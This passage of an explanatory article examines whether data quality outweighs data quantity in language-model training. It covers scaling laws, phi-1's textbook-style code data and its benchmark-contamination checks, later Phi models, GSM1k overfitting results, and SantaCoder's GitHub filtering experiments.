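# Data quality and data quantity in language-model training: the evidence from code and the limits of adding more data

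## How training data affects a language model, and what counts as quality

Training data is the text a language model learns from. It usually includes web pages, books, reference works and computer code, and the largest collections contain trillions of words. Many researchers believe that the quality of this text affects a model's capability more than the quantity does, and that adding more text stops helping beyond some point. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by quality, and partly on which other factors are held fixed when the data changes.

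### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, a shorter stage that trains the model on examples of the behaviour they want.

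Loss is the average error of these predictions on held-out text, which the model did not train on. The error on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so confident wrong predictions add the most to the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 is equivalent to the uncertainty in choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

Researchers measure compute, the amount of calculation used in training, in floating-point operations. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more in the correction that follows. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, so with fixed compute, training on more tokens requires a smaller model.

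Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best split of compute between model size and training data. They concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the two should grow in equal proportion, and tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used the same compute but had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the training tokens.

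Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Because a small model is cheaper to run, developers often train one on far more tokens than the rule suggests. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

Loss also depends on the text being predicted. Chinchilla's loss was 0.667 bits per byte on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and 0.337 on code from GitHub, where programmers publish their work, because code is more predictable. To compare two training sets, a researcher therefore has to test the models trained on them on the same text. If each model were tested on held-out text from its own dataset, the more repetitive dataset would tend to produce the lower loss.

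### Why each further token buys less

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and amount of data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, the error that even an ideal predictor would make because most sentences can continue in more than one way. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the penalty for training on a limited sample of text. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results.

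Diminishing returns follow from the third term. If a developer multiplies the data by k, the term becomes B/(kD)^b, which is k^(-b) times its old value. Halving it requires k^(-b) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/b). When b is 0.3, each halving takes about ten times as much data.

How much more data a halving takes depends on b, and estimates of b vary. The original fit put b at 0.285, which means a halving takes more than eleven times the data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected fit has b at 0.366 and E at 1.82 instead of 1.69, so a halving takes less than seven times the data. It also implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself, whereas the original constants implied about 70. *Scaling Data-Constrained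 Language Models* (2023) estimated b at 0.353 on C4, a cleaned set of web pages, and the constants for code are different again.

For a model with one billion parameters, the corrected formula gives these values:

| Training tokens | Data term | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.356 | 2.53 | – |
| 200 billion | 0.153 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| 2 trillion | 0.066 | 2.24 | 0.09 |
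| 20 trillion | 0.028 | 2.20 | 0.04 |

More data keeps helping throughout this series, but the gains shrink smoothly, so whether to add more depends on the cost. With unlimited data, this model would still have a loss of about 2.17 because its size penalty remains. A larger model would have a lower limit, and with both unlimited size and unlimited data the loss would be E, or 1.82.

Nobody has observed E directly, and the lower rows of the table go well beyond the original experiments, which stopped at about 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fits the original runs well, but its predictions of larger runs from smaller ones become less accurate as the gap in compute widens. The formula also assumes the model trains on each token about once.

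More data can even produce a worse model, which the formula does not allow for. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, performance improved steadily with more tokens. After each version was fine-tuned to follow instructions, however, the one trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% worse on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. A seven-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens.

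In smaller controlled runs, the same team added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters and found that it did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces this fragility to the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction and which developers usually reduce towards the end of pretraining. The paper also reports that fine-tuning with smaller corrections preserves more of what the model knew. On this account, the model did learn from the extra text, but fine-tuning then destroyed more of what it had learned.

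### What people mean by quality

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) notes that "high-quality" has no settled definition for pretraining text. It follows a common usage, in which the term means text that people wrote and probably edited, such as Wikipedia, books, patents and journal articles. In practice the term covers several properties, and a text can have some without the others.

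The most obvious aspect of quality is correctness. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on models that write code, and lists code fragments that do not run, wrong parameters and outdated library calls among the faults in training sets. One example is urllib2, a module that Python 3 no longer includes but that can appear both in training files and in the code a model writes.

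Text can be correct and still teach a model little. A long settings file may have no errors but contain nothing worth learning, whereas a worked exercise includes explanations of its steps. Some developers therefore select or write text for its educational value, which led to the idea of training on textbook-like material.

Other properties, such as duplication and variety, belong to the collection as a whole. Copies add tokens without adding much information, and Albalak and colleagues cite evidence that models memorise passages in proportion to how often they recur. Near-deduplication removes documents that are almost identical. For MassiveText, the collection used to train Gopher and Chinchilla, this step compared documents by their short runs of text and dropped one of any pair whose overlap exceeded 0.8. Removing copies does not ensure variety, since a set of a million distinct sorting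 programs would still leave out most of programming.

Quality also commonly means similarity to a target, which can conflict with variety. To filter Common Crawl for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell ordinary web pages from a reference set that included Wikipedia and books, then kept mostly the pages that resembled the reference set. Such a filter favors the kinds of writing found in its reference set. Albalak and colleagues describe a replication of the filter that favored school newspapers from wealthier and more urban areas.

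If the reference resembles the test, a gain in "quality" may be a gain in relevance. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), models pretrained on 745 gigabytes of C4 only slightly outperformed models pretrained on 16 gigabytes of Wikipedia on three well-known sets of language tests. Many of the tests drew on Wikipedia, so relevance, rather than quality, may explain why 46 times more data helped so little. In the extreme case, called contamination, the training data include the test problems themselves or close variants.

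In the last sense, quality is the effect a text has on a model trained on it, regardless of how the text looks. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) compares versions of a web corpus by training otherwise identical models of 1.71 billion parameters on the same number of tokens from each version. This kind of experiment, which changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed, is called an ablation.

*DsDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) estimates how much training on each passage of C4 lowers a model's loss on chosen tasks. Selecting passages by these estimates reliably beat random selection, while two standard filters that select text similar to the tasks did not. Some of the passages *DsDM* selected looked like nonsense, which suggests that human judgement of quality can be a poor guide to usefulness.

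### Fixing quality before the test

The definition of quality that matters most to a developer is measured effect, or how much the data improves the model. Under that definition, the common claim that good data improves a model is true by definition, and no experiment could disprove it. The claim can be tested only if researchers fix the measure of quality before training, or measure the data's usefulness on some tasks and check it on different ones. Engstrom and colleagues took the second approach. They selected text using three tasks and tested on a wider set of benchmarks, where their models matched models trained with twice the compute on randomly selected text.

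Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, took the first approach. They scored fine-tuning examples on four simple measures, divided each ranking into low, middle and high groups with about equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each group. The best predictor was the length of the answer relative to the prompt. Similarity in meaning between prompt and answer did well on one dataset, but on the other the middle group beat the high group. Because results can contradict a measure in this way, it is a testable hypothesis about quality. The study used a single random seed, and the models differed much more clearly in prediction error than in the grades their answers received.

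Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added quality to the scaling law. They corrupted known shares of the training text and defined Q as the share left intact, so a set with 10% corruption has a Q of 0.9. The data term then becomes B/(D^b Q^g), where g is a fitted constant. Under this formula, poor text is equivalent to a smaller amount of clean text. Halving Q raises the data term by a factor of 2^g, and a developer can undo this by multiplying the amount of data, D, by 2^(g/b). Artificial noise only crudely approximates the faults of real web pages, but the formula gives a precise way to describe how quality and quantity might trade off.

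### HumanEval, MBPP and pass@1

Code suits these questions because a computer can check the answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem gives the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs it against an average of 7.7 tests. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. They ran the code instead of comparing its text with a reference solution because wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did.

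Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Because the result of one attempt depends partly on luck, Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and averaged the share that passed. Codex, their 12-billion-parameter model with extra training on GitHub code, scored 28.8%, and GPT-3 scored zero. A Codex model with only 300 million parameters scored 13.2%, slightly ahead of GPT-J, a model twenty times its size whose training data was about 8% GitHub code.

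*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google, 2021) introduced MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems. It has 974 short tasks, 500 of them for testing. Each task has a description of about one sentence and three tests that the model can see. Crowdworkers wrote the tasks, and some were ambiguous. After the team checked and edited 100 of them, the same model's success rate on those tasks rose from 63% to 79%, so MBPP scores depend partly on how clearly the tasks are worded.

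Both sets are small. If the 164 HumanEval problems are treated as a random sample of problems of their kind, a score near 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better. The best models also score close to the maximum. CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, listed leading models at 95% to 97% on HumanEval in spring 2026, a spread of about four problems. A saturated benchmark can still serve as a coarse filter, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes, but it ranks the best models poorly. Researchers now use HumanEval mainly to compare small models and early training runs, and pretraining studies such as *daVinci-LLM* (2026) still use both sets.

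### Two readings of the claim

The claim that quality matters more than quantity can mean that, with model size, compute and number of tokens fixed, training on better text improves a model more than a feasible increase in data would have. This is compatible with the formula of Subramanyam and colleagues, in which enough additional poor text always matches the gain from better text.

It can also mean that quality matters more at any budget, so that adding more poor text never makes up the difference. This is true only if better text changes the shape of the curve, by lowering the floor or increasing b, when both models are evaluated on the same test. Better text must also keep its advantage after the supply of it runs out and the developer has to choose between repeating it and adding worse text. An experiment with one model size and one amount of data can support the first reading, but it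 cannot establish the second.

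## Phi-1: a small code model trained on textbook-style data

The strong claim for data quality in code models goes back to phi-1, a model for writing Python that Microsoft Research presented in June 2023. It had 1.3 billion parameters and trained for four days on eight GPUs, yet it solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval and 55.5% of those in MBPP on the first attempt. StarCoder, an open code model with 15.5 billion parameters, scored 33.6% on HumanEval, or 40.8% with a specially chosen prompt.

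*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) credits phi-1's scores to its data. The work built on TinyStories, a project in which two of the researchers had trained very small models on simple generated stories. They took TinyStories to show that better data can "dramatically change the shape of the scaling laws", which is a stronger claim than that good data helps at a fixed budget.

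### The three datasets

The team began by reading random samples of public code. Many files made no sense without other files, and many only defined constants or configured windows. When a file contained an algorithm, it was often inside a long, poorly documented function. The team guessed that a model would learn more from material with the qualities of a good textbook.

The first dataset started from the Python files in The Stack, a large public collection of openly licensed code, and material from the question-and-answer site StackOverflow, which together came to more than 35 billion tokens. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 of the files by "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts".

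They then trained a classifier to predict GPT-4's ratings. Its input was an embedding, a list of numbers that an older code model, CodeGen, computes to represent a file. They used the classifier to rate the whole collection and kept about 6 billion tokens, roughly a sixth. One highly rated file in the paper has short functions that compute distances between vectors, while a low-rated one, from a text-editor plug-in, sets more than a dozen variables without computing anything.

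GPT-3.5 wrote the second dataset, just under a billion tokens of synthetic Python textbooks that mix explanation with code. One passage defines a singular matrix and then gives a function that tests for one. Without varied prompts, a language model tends to write the same textbook repeatedly, so the team changed the topic and the intended audience from one prompt to the next.

GPT-3.5 also wrote the third dataset, about 880,000 exercises totalling 180 million tokens. Each exercise is formatted like a HumanEval problem, with a solution added. The team used the filtered code and the textbooks for pretraining and the exercises for fine-tuning. They withheld some details of how they generated the text for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

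### What the filter added

The clearest evidence about quality comes from smaller models with 350 million parameters, which the team trained on different versions of the data:

| Pretraining data | HumanEval | Problems solved, of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered code, about 200 billion tokens read | 12.19% | 20 |
| Filtered code, about 75 billion tokens read | 17.68% | 29 |
| Filtered code and synthetic textbooks | 20.12% | 33 |

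The model trained on unfiltered code had levelled off by the end of its 96,000 training steps. A model with the same number of parameters, trained on a filtered dataset one-sixth the size, overtook it within 36,000 steps and used less than half the compute. This supports the modest version of the claim, that better text improves a model more than a feasible increase in ordinary text does.

The plateau also gives some support to the stronger reading. The 200 billion tokens were about six passes over the same 35 billion, so fresh code might have helped more than further repeats. But two other small models trained on ordinary code scored about the same, with 13.2% for the 300-million-parameter Codex after 100 billion tokens and 12.8% for a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model after 577 billion. So more ordinary code would probably not have closed the gap on HumanEval for a model of this size.

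The gap is nine problems, or 5.5 points, with a standard error of about four points. Both models attempted the same problems, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller, but calculating how much smaller would require problem-by-problem results. With the textbooks added, the model solved four more problems, which could easily be chance.

The filtered data's relevance to the test could also explain part of the gain. GPT-4 rated files by how useful they were for learning basic coding, and HumanEval tests basic coding. Discarding plug-in code does not lower a model's score on such a test, though it may hurt performance on other tasks. Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledge that phi-1 is weaker than larger models on particular programming interfaces and less common packages.

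### The exercises and the jump to 50.6%

The 1.3-billion-parameter model solved about 48 problems (29%) after pretraining and 83 (50.6%) after seven more hours of fine-tuning on the exercises. The exercises made up less than 3% of the unique tokens but produced most of phi-1's advantage over other models. They helped the smaller model even more. Filtering and textbooks together had raised its score from 20 problems to 33, and the exercises raised it to 74 (45%).

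The team saved the model every 1,000 steps during fine-tuning and kept the best version. If they used HumanEval to choose it, this would have slightly inflated the model's HumanEval score.

Fine-tuning also seemed to help with tasks that the exercises did not cover, such as writing programs with Pygame, a library for games, and Tkinter, a library for graphical interfaces. Gunasekar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helped the model reorganise what it had learned in pretraining. If so, the exercises mainly made existing knowledge usable. The evidence is a handful of examples that the team chose.

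### Seven billion tokens or fifty billion

The paper's comparison tables list phi-1's data as 7 billion tokens, counting only unique tokens. Pretraining ran for about eight epochs, or full passes over the data, for a total of slightly more than 50 billion tokens.

Comparisons between phi-1 and other models depend on whether repeated tokens are counted. According to the paper, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Replit used 100 times more training tokens than phi-1. Replit's 525 billion tokens are 75 times phi-1's unique tokens but only about ten times phi-1's total training tokens, counting repeats.

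Phi-1 still took very little compute to train. By the 6ND rule, it used about 4 × 10^20 operations, while StarCoder, which trained on a trillion tokens, used about 230 times as many. Neither figure includes the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were needed to create the phi-1 datasets.

### HumanEval problems that resemble the exercises

GPT-3.5 wrote the exercises in HumanEval's format, so some of them might be reworded HumanEval problems. The team first searched for 13-word sequences that appeared in both sets. Four HumanEval problems had such overlaps, but in all four cases the tasks were unrelated and the shared wording was a coincidence.

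They then used a finer method, which compared embeddings and syntax trees. A syntax tree represents the structure of a program and ignores names and comments, so two programs can match even if they share no wording. The team varied the threshold for a match between trees from 0.95 (strict) to 0.8 (loose). At each threshold, they divided HumanEval into problems with and without a close match among the exercises. They also deleted the matching exercises and retrained the model.

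| HumanEval problems | Phi-1 | Phi-1 retrained without the matches | StarCoder with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.95: 71 with a match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| Threshold 0.95: 93 without | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| Threshold 0.8: 116 with a match | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| Threshold 0.8: 48 without | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |

Phi-1 solved 83 problems and StarCoder solved 68. At the strict threshold, phi-1 solved 17 more than StarCoder of the problems that resembled its exercises and two fewer of the rest, so its whole lead came from the first group. Those problems are also easier, since StarCoder did about twice as well on them as on the rest without having trained on the exercises. But the difference in difficulty does not explain why phi-1 led by 24 percentage points on the similar problems and trailed slightly on the others.

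The lead of 24 points is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The near-tie on the other 93 problems is less certain, because with so few problems phi-1 could really be ten points better or worse than StarCoder on that kind of task.

To check for contamination, Gunasekar and colleagues deleted exercises that resembled the test problems and retrained the model. At the loosest similarity threshold they deleted 354,000 exercises, about 40% of the total, and the retrained model still solved 74 problems. The full set of exercises had raised the number solved from about 48 to 83. At most about a quarter of that gain therefore depended on the deleted exercises, so near-copies of test problems are not the main explanation for it.

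The same numbers weaken the claim that the retrained model beat StarCoder. The paper calls the lead large, but it is six problems, or 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 5.5. A tie would still be remarkable for a model with a twelfth of the parameters, although StarCoder covers many programming languages and phi-1 covers only Python.

### Fifty new problems

The team also commissioned 50 new problems from colleagues who had seen neither the exercises nor the final model. It told them to write tasks unlikely to appear in real code or as coding exercises. In one, the model must write a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares every second entry, drops the small values and removes duplicates. GPT-4 graded each answer from 0 to 10, and nobody ran the code against tests.

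| Model | Parameters | New problems | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono-350M | 350 million | 19% | 13% |
| Phi-1-small | 350 million | 45% | 45% |
| Phi-1 before the exercises | 1.3 billion | 37% | 29% |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 52% | 51% |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 51% | 34% |

Phi-1 leads StarCoder by 17 points on HumanEval but by only one point on these 50 problems. The paper calls phi-1's score significantly higher, but a one-point difference on so few problems cannot support that claim. HumanEval therefore seems to have overstated phi-1's advantage.

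Other results in the table favor the approach more. Training on the exercises raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score by 15 points on problems designed to be unlike them, a gain that practice for HumanEval alone would not explain. The small version of phi-1 also scored far above a CodeGen model of the same size. However, GPT-4 graded the answers, and it may favor code that resembles the output of OpenAI's own models. Running tests would have avoided that risk.

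### Test-like exercises or a good teacher

Two things other than textbook quality could also explain the results. The first is that fine-tuning trained the model on the format of the test. Pruning removed exercises that resembled particular HumanEval problems, but the 525,000 that remained were still short Python functions with a description and a solution. Fine-tuning on them teaches a model to produce the kind of answer HumanEval requires. This skill is useful to anyone who wants short functions, but HumanEval scores will understate the ability of models without similar training.

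The other is distillation, in which a small model learns by imitating the output of a larger one. GPT-3.5 scored 47% on HumanEval, close to phi-1's 50.6%. On this view, phi-1 needed few tokens because GPT-3.5's textbooks and exercises condensed what that model had learned about programming from a much larger body of text. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) similarly states that earlier Phi models "largely distill" the abilities of a teacher model, which it identifies as GPT-4.

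Gunasekar and colleagues also noticed a high rate of errors in GPT-3.5's text and expected better results from GPT-4. The synthetic data was useful despite these errors, so strict correctness does not explain its value. Training a model on the same number of human-written exercises would help separate the effect of the exercise format from the effect of using GPT-3.5 to write them.

Neither explanation applies as strongly to the gain from filtering. The filtered code included nothing written by GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 contributed only ratings. The gain, from 12.19% to 17.68%, is smaller than the headline result but is better evidence that the choice of existing text matters.

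The filtered code also has a contamination problem. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) cites an analysis by Riddell and colleagues that found 18.9% of HumanEval problems (about 31) in The Stack. The pruning experiment covered only the exercises, so it could not correct for this. StarCoder was also trained on The Stack, which makes its comparison with phi-1 fairer. However, a filter that favors short, self-contained functions could have concentrated the leaked solutions in phi-1's training data.

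A model that generates training data can also introduce contamination. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found test problems in CodeAlpaca, a GPT-generated fine-tuning set, and cited phi-1 as another case of subtle contamination.

Developers now routinely check synthetic data for overlap with test problems. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) searched for ten-token overlaps with its tests and flagged at most 0.057% of generated documents. *ExecVerify* (2026), which trains models to reason about running code, compared embeddings and found no example above its similarity threshold of 0.95. Such checks can rule out copies, but they are less useful for detecting training on similar tasks. For phi-1, the search for shared wording found no real matches, while the comparison of syntax trees found 71 HumanEval problems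 that closely resembled training exercises.

### Later Phi models read far more text

Microsoft kept the emphasis on quality in later Phi models but greatly increased the quantity:

| Model | Date | Parameters | Unique tokens | Tokens read | Tokens read per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3 billion | 7 billion | 50 billion | 39 |
| Phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3 billion | 30 billion | 150 billion | 115 |
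| Phi-1.5-web | September 2023 | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 300 billion | 231 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | 3.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 714 |

Phi-1.5 extended the method to common sense and general knowledge. Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text to phi-1's data and kept the architecture the same. They also trained one version only on filtered web pages and code, and another on a mixture. On HumanEval, the web-only model scored 17.2%, phi-1.5 34.1%, and the mixture model 41.4%. The three models ranked in the same order on MBPP.

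The mixture's advantage suggests that web text added something the synthetic text lacked. But the model trained on the mixture also saw twice as many tokens as phi-1.5, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Unlike the web-only model, both models also trained on phi-1's code data, so the doubts about test-like exercises apply to them too.

The later phi-4 was trained on about 200 times as many tokens as phi-1, with roughly 2,000 times the compute. Abdin and colleagues took 40% of the tokens from synthetic data, which they used nearly 14 times over, and 15% from filtered web pages, which they used about once. They selected the web pages with classifiers trained on about a million ratings by language models, ten times as many as phi-1's filter had used.

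Phi-4 scored 82.6% on HumanEval, but it differed from phi-1 in size, data and later training, so the improvement doesn't show which change mattered most. In one narrower experiment, the phi-4 team trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone and compared it with phi-3-medium, an earlier model of similar size also trained on web text. The synthetic-only model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 5 points higher on MBPP, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. A model trained with rewritten web pages as half of its data scored 13.3 points higher than phi-3-medium on HumanEval and only 7.7 points lower on TriviaQA.

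This fits the idea that a small, carefully made collection can teach a model much of basic programming, which relies on a limited set of methods. But a model cannot learn facts that are missing from its training data. The final phi-4 mixture therefore included web text chosen for the knowledge it contained, although mixtures with more synthetic data had done slightly better on average. Even so, phi-4 correctly answered only 3% of the questions in SimpleQA, another factual test, compared with 39.4% for GPT-4o.

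Human writing also remained important as raw material. The phi-4 team generated most of its synthetic data from passages of web pages, books and code, and found that minor errors in these passages could make the generated text much worse. Questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones.

Later releases built on phi-4, so their own training token counts understate the total data behind them. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning the finished phi-4 to work through problems at length. VentureBeat reported that fine-tuning the related Phi-4-reasoning-plus used 16 billion tokens, about 8.3 billion of them unique, which is more unique text than phi-1 used in all of its training.

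Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B followed in March 2026. According to VentureBeat, it trained on about 200 billion tokens of text and images, a fifth of what competitors used. But *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) shows that the team started from Phi-4-Reasoning, so the model also builds on phi-4's training on 10 trillion tokens.

Microsoft is replacing Phi Silica, its small Phi model on Windows (3.8 billion parameters), with Aion Instruct (2.3 billion), as Al-Joundi (2026) announced in November in *Microsoft Aion Instruct*. Al-Joundi gives no figures for training data but promises a technical report.

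### Tests on fresh problems

The best independent check on the Phi series concerns arithmetic. Phi-1.5 had scored 40.2% on GSM8k, a set of school word problems, by writing short programs that computed the answers, while the web-only version scored under 3%. The gap could reflect reasoning ability, training on similar problems, or both.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI built a new test, GSM1k, to find out how far such scores could be trusted. They had people write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8k without help from language models, and kept the problems private. A model that had adapted to GSM8k should do worse on GSM1k, while one that had learned general arithmetic should do equally well on both.

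This comparison works only if the sets are equally hard. The team matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In a timed trial, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old. Two language models released before GSM8k existed did about equally well on both.

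Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size and release, while leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude showed little or no drop. Phi-2, the successor to phi-1.5, lost 6%, so its GSM8k score was inflated. Most of its ability was real, however, because it still solved about half of the new problems, roughly as many as Llama 2 70B, a model with over 25 times its parameters.

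Zhang and colleagues tested whether leaked test problems explained the drops by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to show larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models assigned the text a fairly low probability, and another model family had been trained on a few of the problems without any clear effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also cause overfitting indirectly, by collecting training data similar to a benchmark or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. Phi-1's exercises raise the first concern for code, although GSM1k did not test code.

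The phi-4 team tightened its removal of test problems from the training data. It then tested the model on the November 2024 American Mathematics Competitions, which took place after data collection had ended, so the problems could not have leaked into the training data. Phi-4 scored higher than other models of its size and several much larger ones. Microsoft ran this test itself, and the test covers only competition mathematics, but it is good evidence that phi-4's mathematical ability extends beyond familiar benchmarks.

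## Selecting GitHub code: which quality filters help and which hurt

Phi-1's classifier relied on GPT-4's ratings of how educational code was. Many developers of code models have used simpler signs of quality that a programmer might trust, such as a project's popularity or the presence of comments. Such rules take little compute to apply to millions of files, but they help only if the code that people value is also the most useful for training a model. BigCode, an open research collaboration that builds language models for code, tested this assumption in 2022.

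### SantaCoder's four filters

*SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested four filters on 268 gigabytes of Python, Java and JavaScript from The Stack, the collection that also supplied most of phi-1's code. The team had already removed near-copies, files with abnormal line lengths and files containing benchmark problems. They applied the four filters one at a time and trained a separate model on each result.

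The stars filter kept only files from repositories with at least five stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars, and the filter removed 69% of the data by volume. Earlier projects had also used stars to choose training code.

The comment filter was based on the assumption that good code is well documented. It dropped files whose ratio of comment characters to code characters was below 1% or above 80%. It had an upper limit because files with very high ratios had turned out to be of poor quality. Together the two limits removed 20% of the data.

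The third filter was a stricter form of near-deduplication. The original version treated two files as copies if the overlap between their sets of words exceeded 0.85. In a sample of 200,000 Python files, about 20% of the matches found by comparing single words were false. The team therefore compared runs of five words, which unrelated programs rarely share, and lowered the threshold to 0.7. This removed another 20% of the data.

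The last filter removed files with a low ratio of characters to tokens. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, usually fits several characters of ordinary code into each token, but it breaks encoded data and random strings into many short pieces. The team dropped Python files with fewer than 2.5 characters per token and set similar limits for Java and JavaScript. These limits removed about 5% of the data.

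Each model had 1.1 billion parameters and trained on 118 billion tokens, so size and compute were fixed. The team tested the models on MultiPL-E, which translates HumanEval and MBPP into other programming languages, and on a task in which the model had to reproduce a missing line of code exactly. The table gives averages over the three languages:

| Training data | Data kept | HumanEval pass@1 | MBPP pass@1 | Missing lines reproduced |
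|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base data | 100% | 11% | 25% | 56% |
| At least five stars | 31% | 9% | 20% | 49% |
| Comment ratio | 80% | 12% | 26% | 55% |
| Stricter near-deduplication | 80% | 13% | 27% | 56% |
| Character-to-token ratio | 95% | 12% | 25% | 59% |

The stars filter had the clearest effect, and it was harmful. The model trained on starred repositories scored below the base model on all three tasks in all three languages.

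Stricter near-deduplication improved function writing most consistently. When the models had 100 attempts at each problem, it raised the share of problems solved at least once by 1 to 4 percentage points on both benchmarks in every language. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, and the results across languages are not independent because the problems are translations of each other, but finding gains in every case suggests a small real benefit. The comment filter's results were more mixed, with gains in Python and a slight loss on MBPP in Java.

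For the final model, SantaCoder, the team combined the comment filter with stricter near-deduplication and doubled the training to 236 billion tokens. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 41% of the HumanEval problems in Java, 47% in JavaScript and 49% in Python. The best results for any single filter at 118 billion tokens were 38%, 37% and 38%. Combining the filters may account for some of the difference, but in JavaScript and Python the longer training probably improved results more than any of the filters did.

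### Why popularity was a poor guide

The starred dataset may have been too small. Its 83 gigabytes come to between 21 and 28 billion tokens, assuming three to four characters per token, which is typical for code. Training therefore went through the starred files four to six times, while the base model's training went through its data less than twice.

Ben Allal and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the starred model fell behind early in training, when repetition should have mattered least. The final SantaCoder was also trained on at least three passes over its filtered data, by the same estimate, and still improved greatly. The team did not train a model on a random 83 gigabytes of the base data, which would have shown how much of the drop in performance came from the smaller dataset.

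Lost variety is a more likely cause. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also found that selecting by stars gave worse results, and suggests that it can reduce diversity and distort the mix of code. Stars also apply to a whole repository, whereas a model learns from individual files. People give stars to software they find useful, which has little to do with how much a model can learn from its source files. A popular web framework, for example, may contain thousands of lines of settings and tests, while an unknown student's repository may contain a clear sorting function of the kind HumanEval tests.

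The starred model did do better at one task, writing descriptions of Python functions. It scored 18.0 for similarity to the original descriptions, against the base model's 17.7. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute such differences to the share of Python in the training data, which the stars filter had raised from 28% to 32%. A filter can therefore change a score by changing the mix of languages.

Some developers still filter repositories by stars. *daVinci-LLM*, which trained a model with three billion parameters, kept only repositories with at least ten stars when collecting its own code from GitHub. It also used a larger set of GitHub code chosen by licence, which may have restored some of the variety lost to the star filter. It did not test the filter's effect.

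### Teaching a filter by example

A developer can train a classifier on examples of good code and use it to find similar files, instead of writing a rule. *Arctic-SnowCoder* (Wei, Han and Samdani, 2024), from the data company Snowflake, used this approach to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model in three phases.

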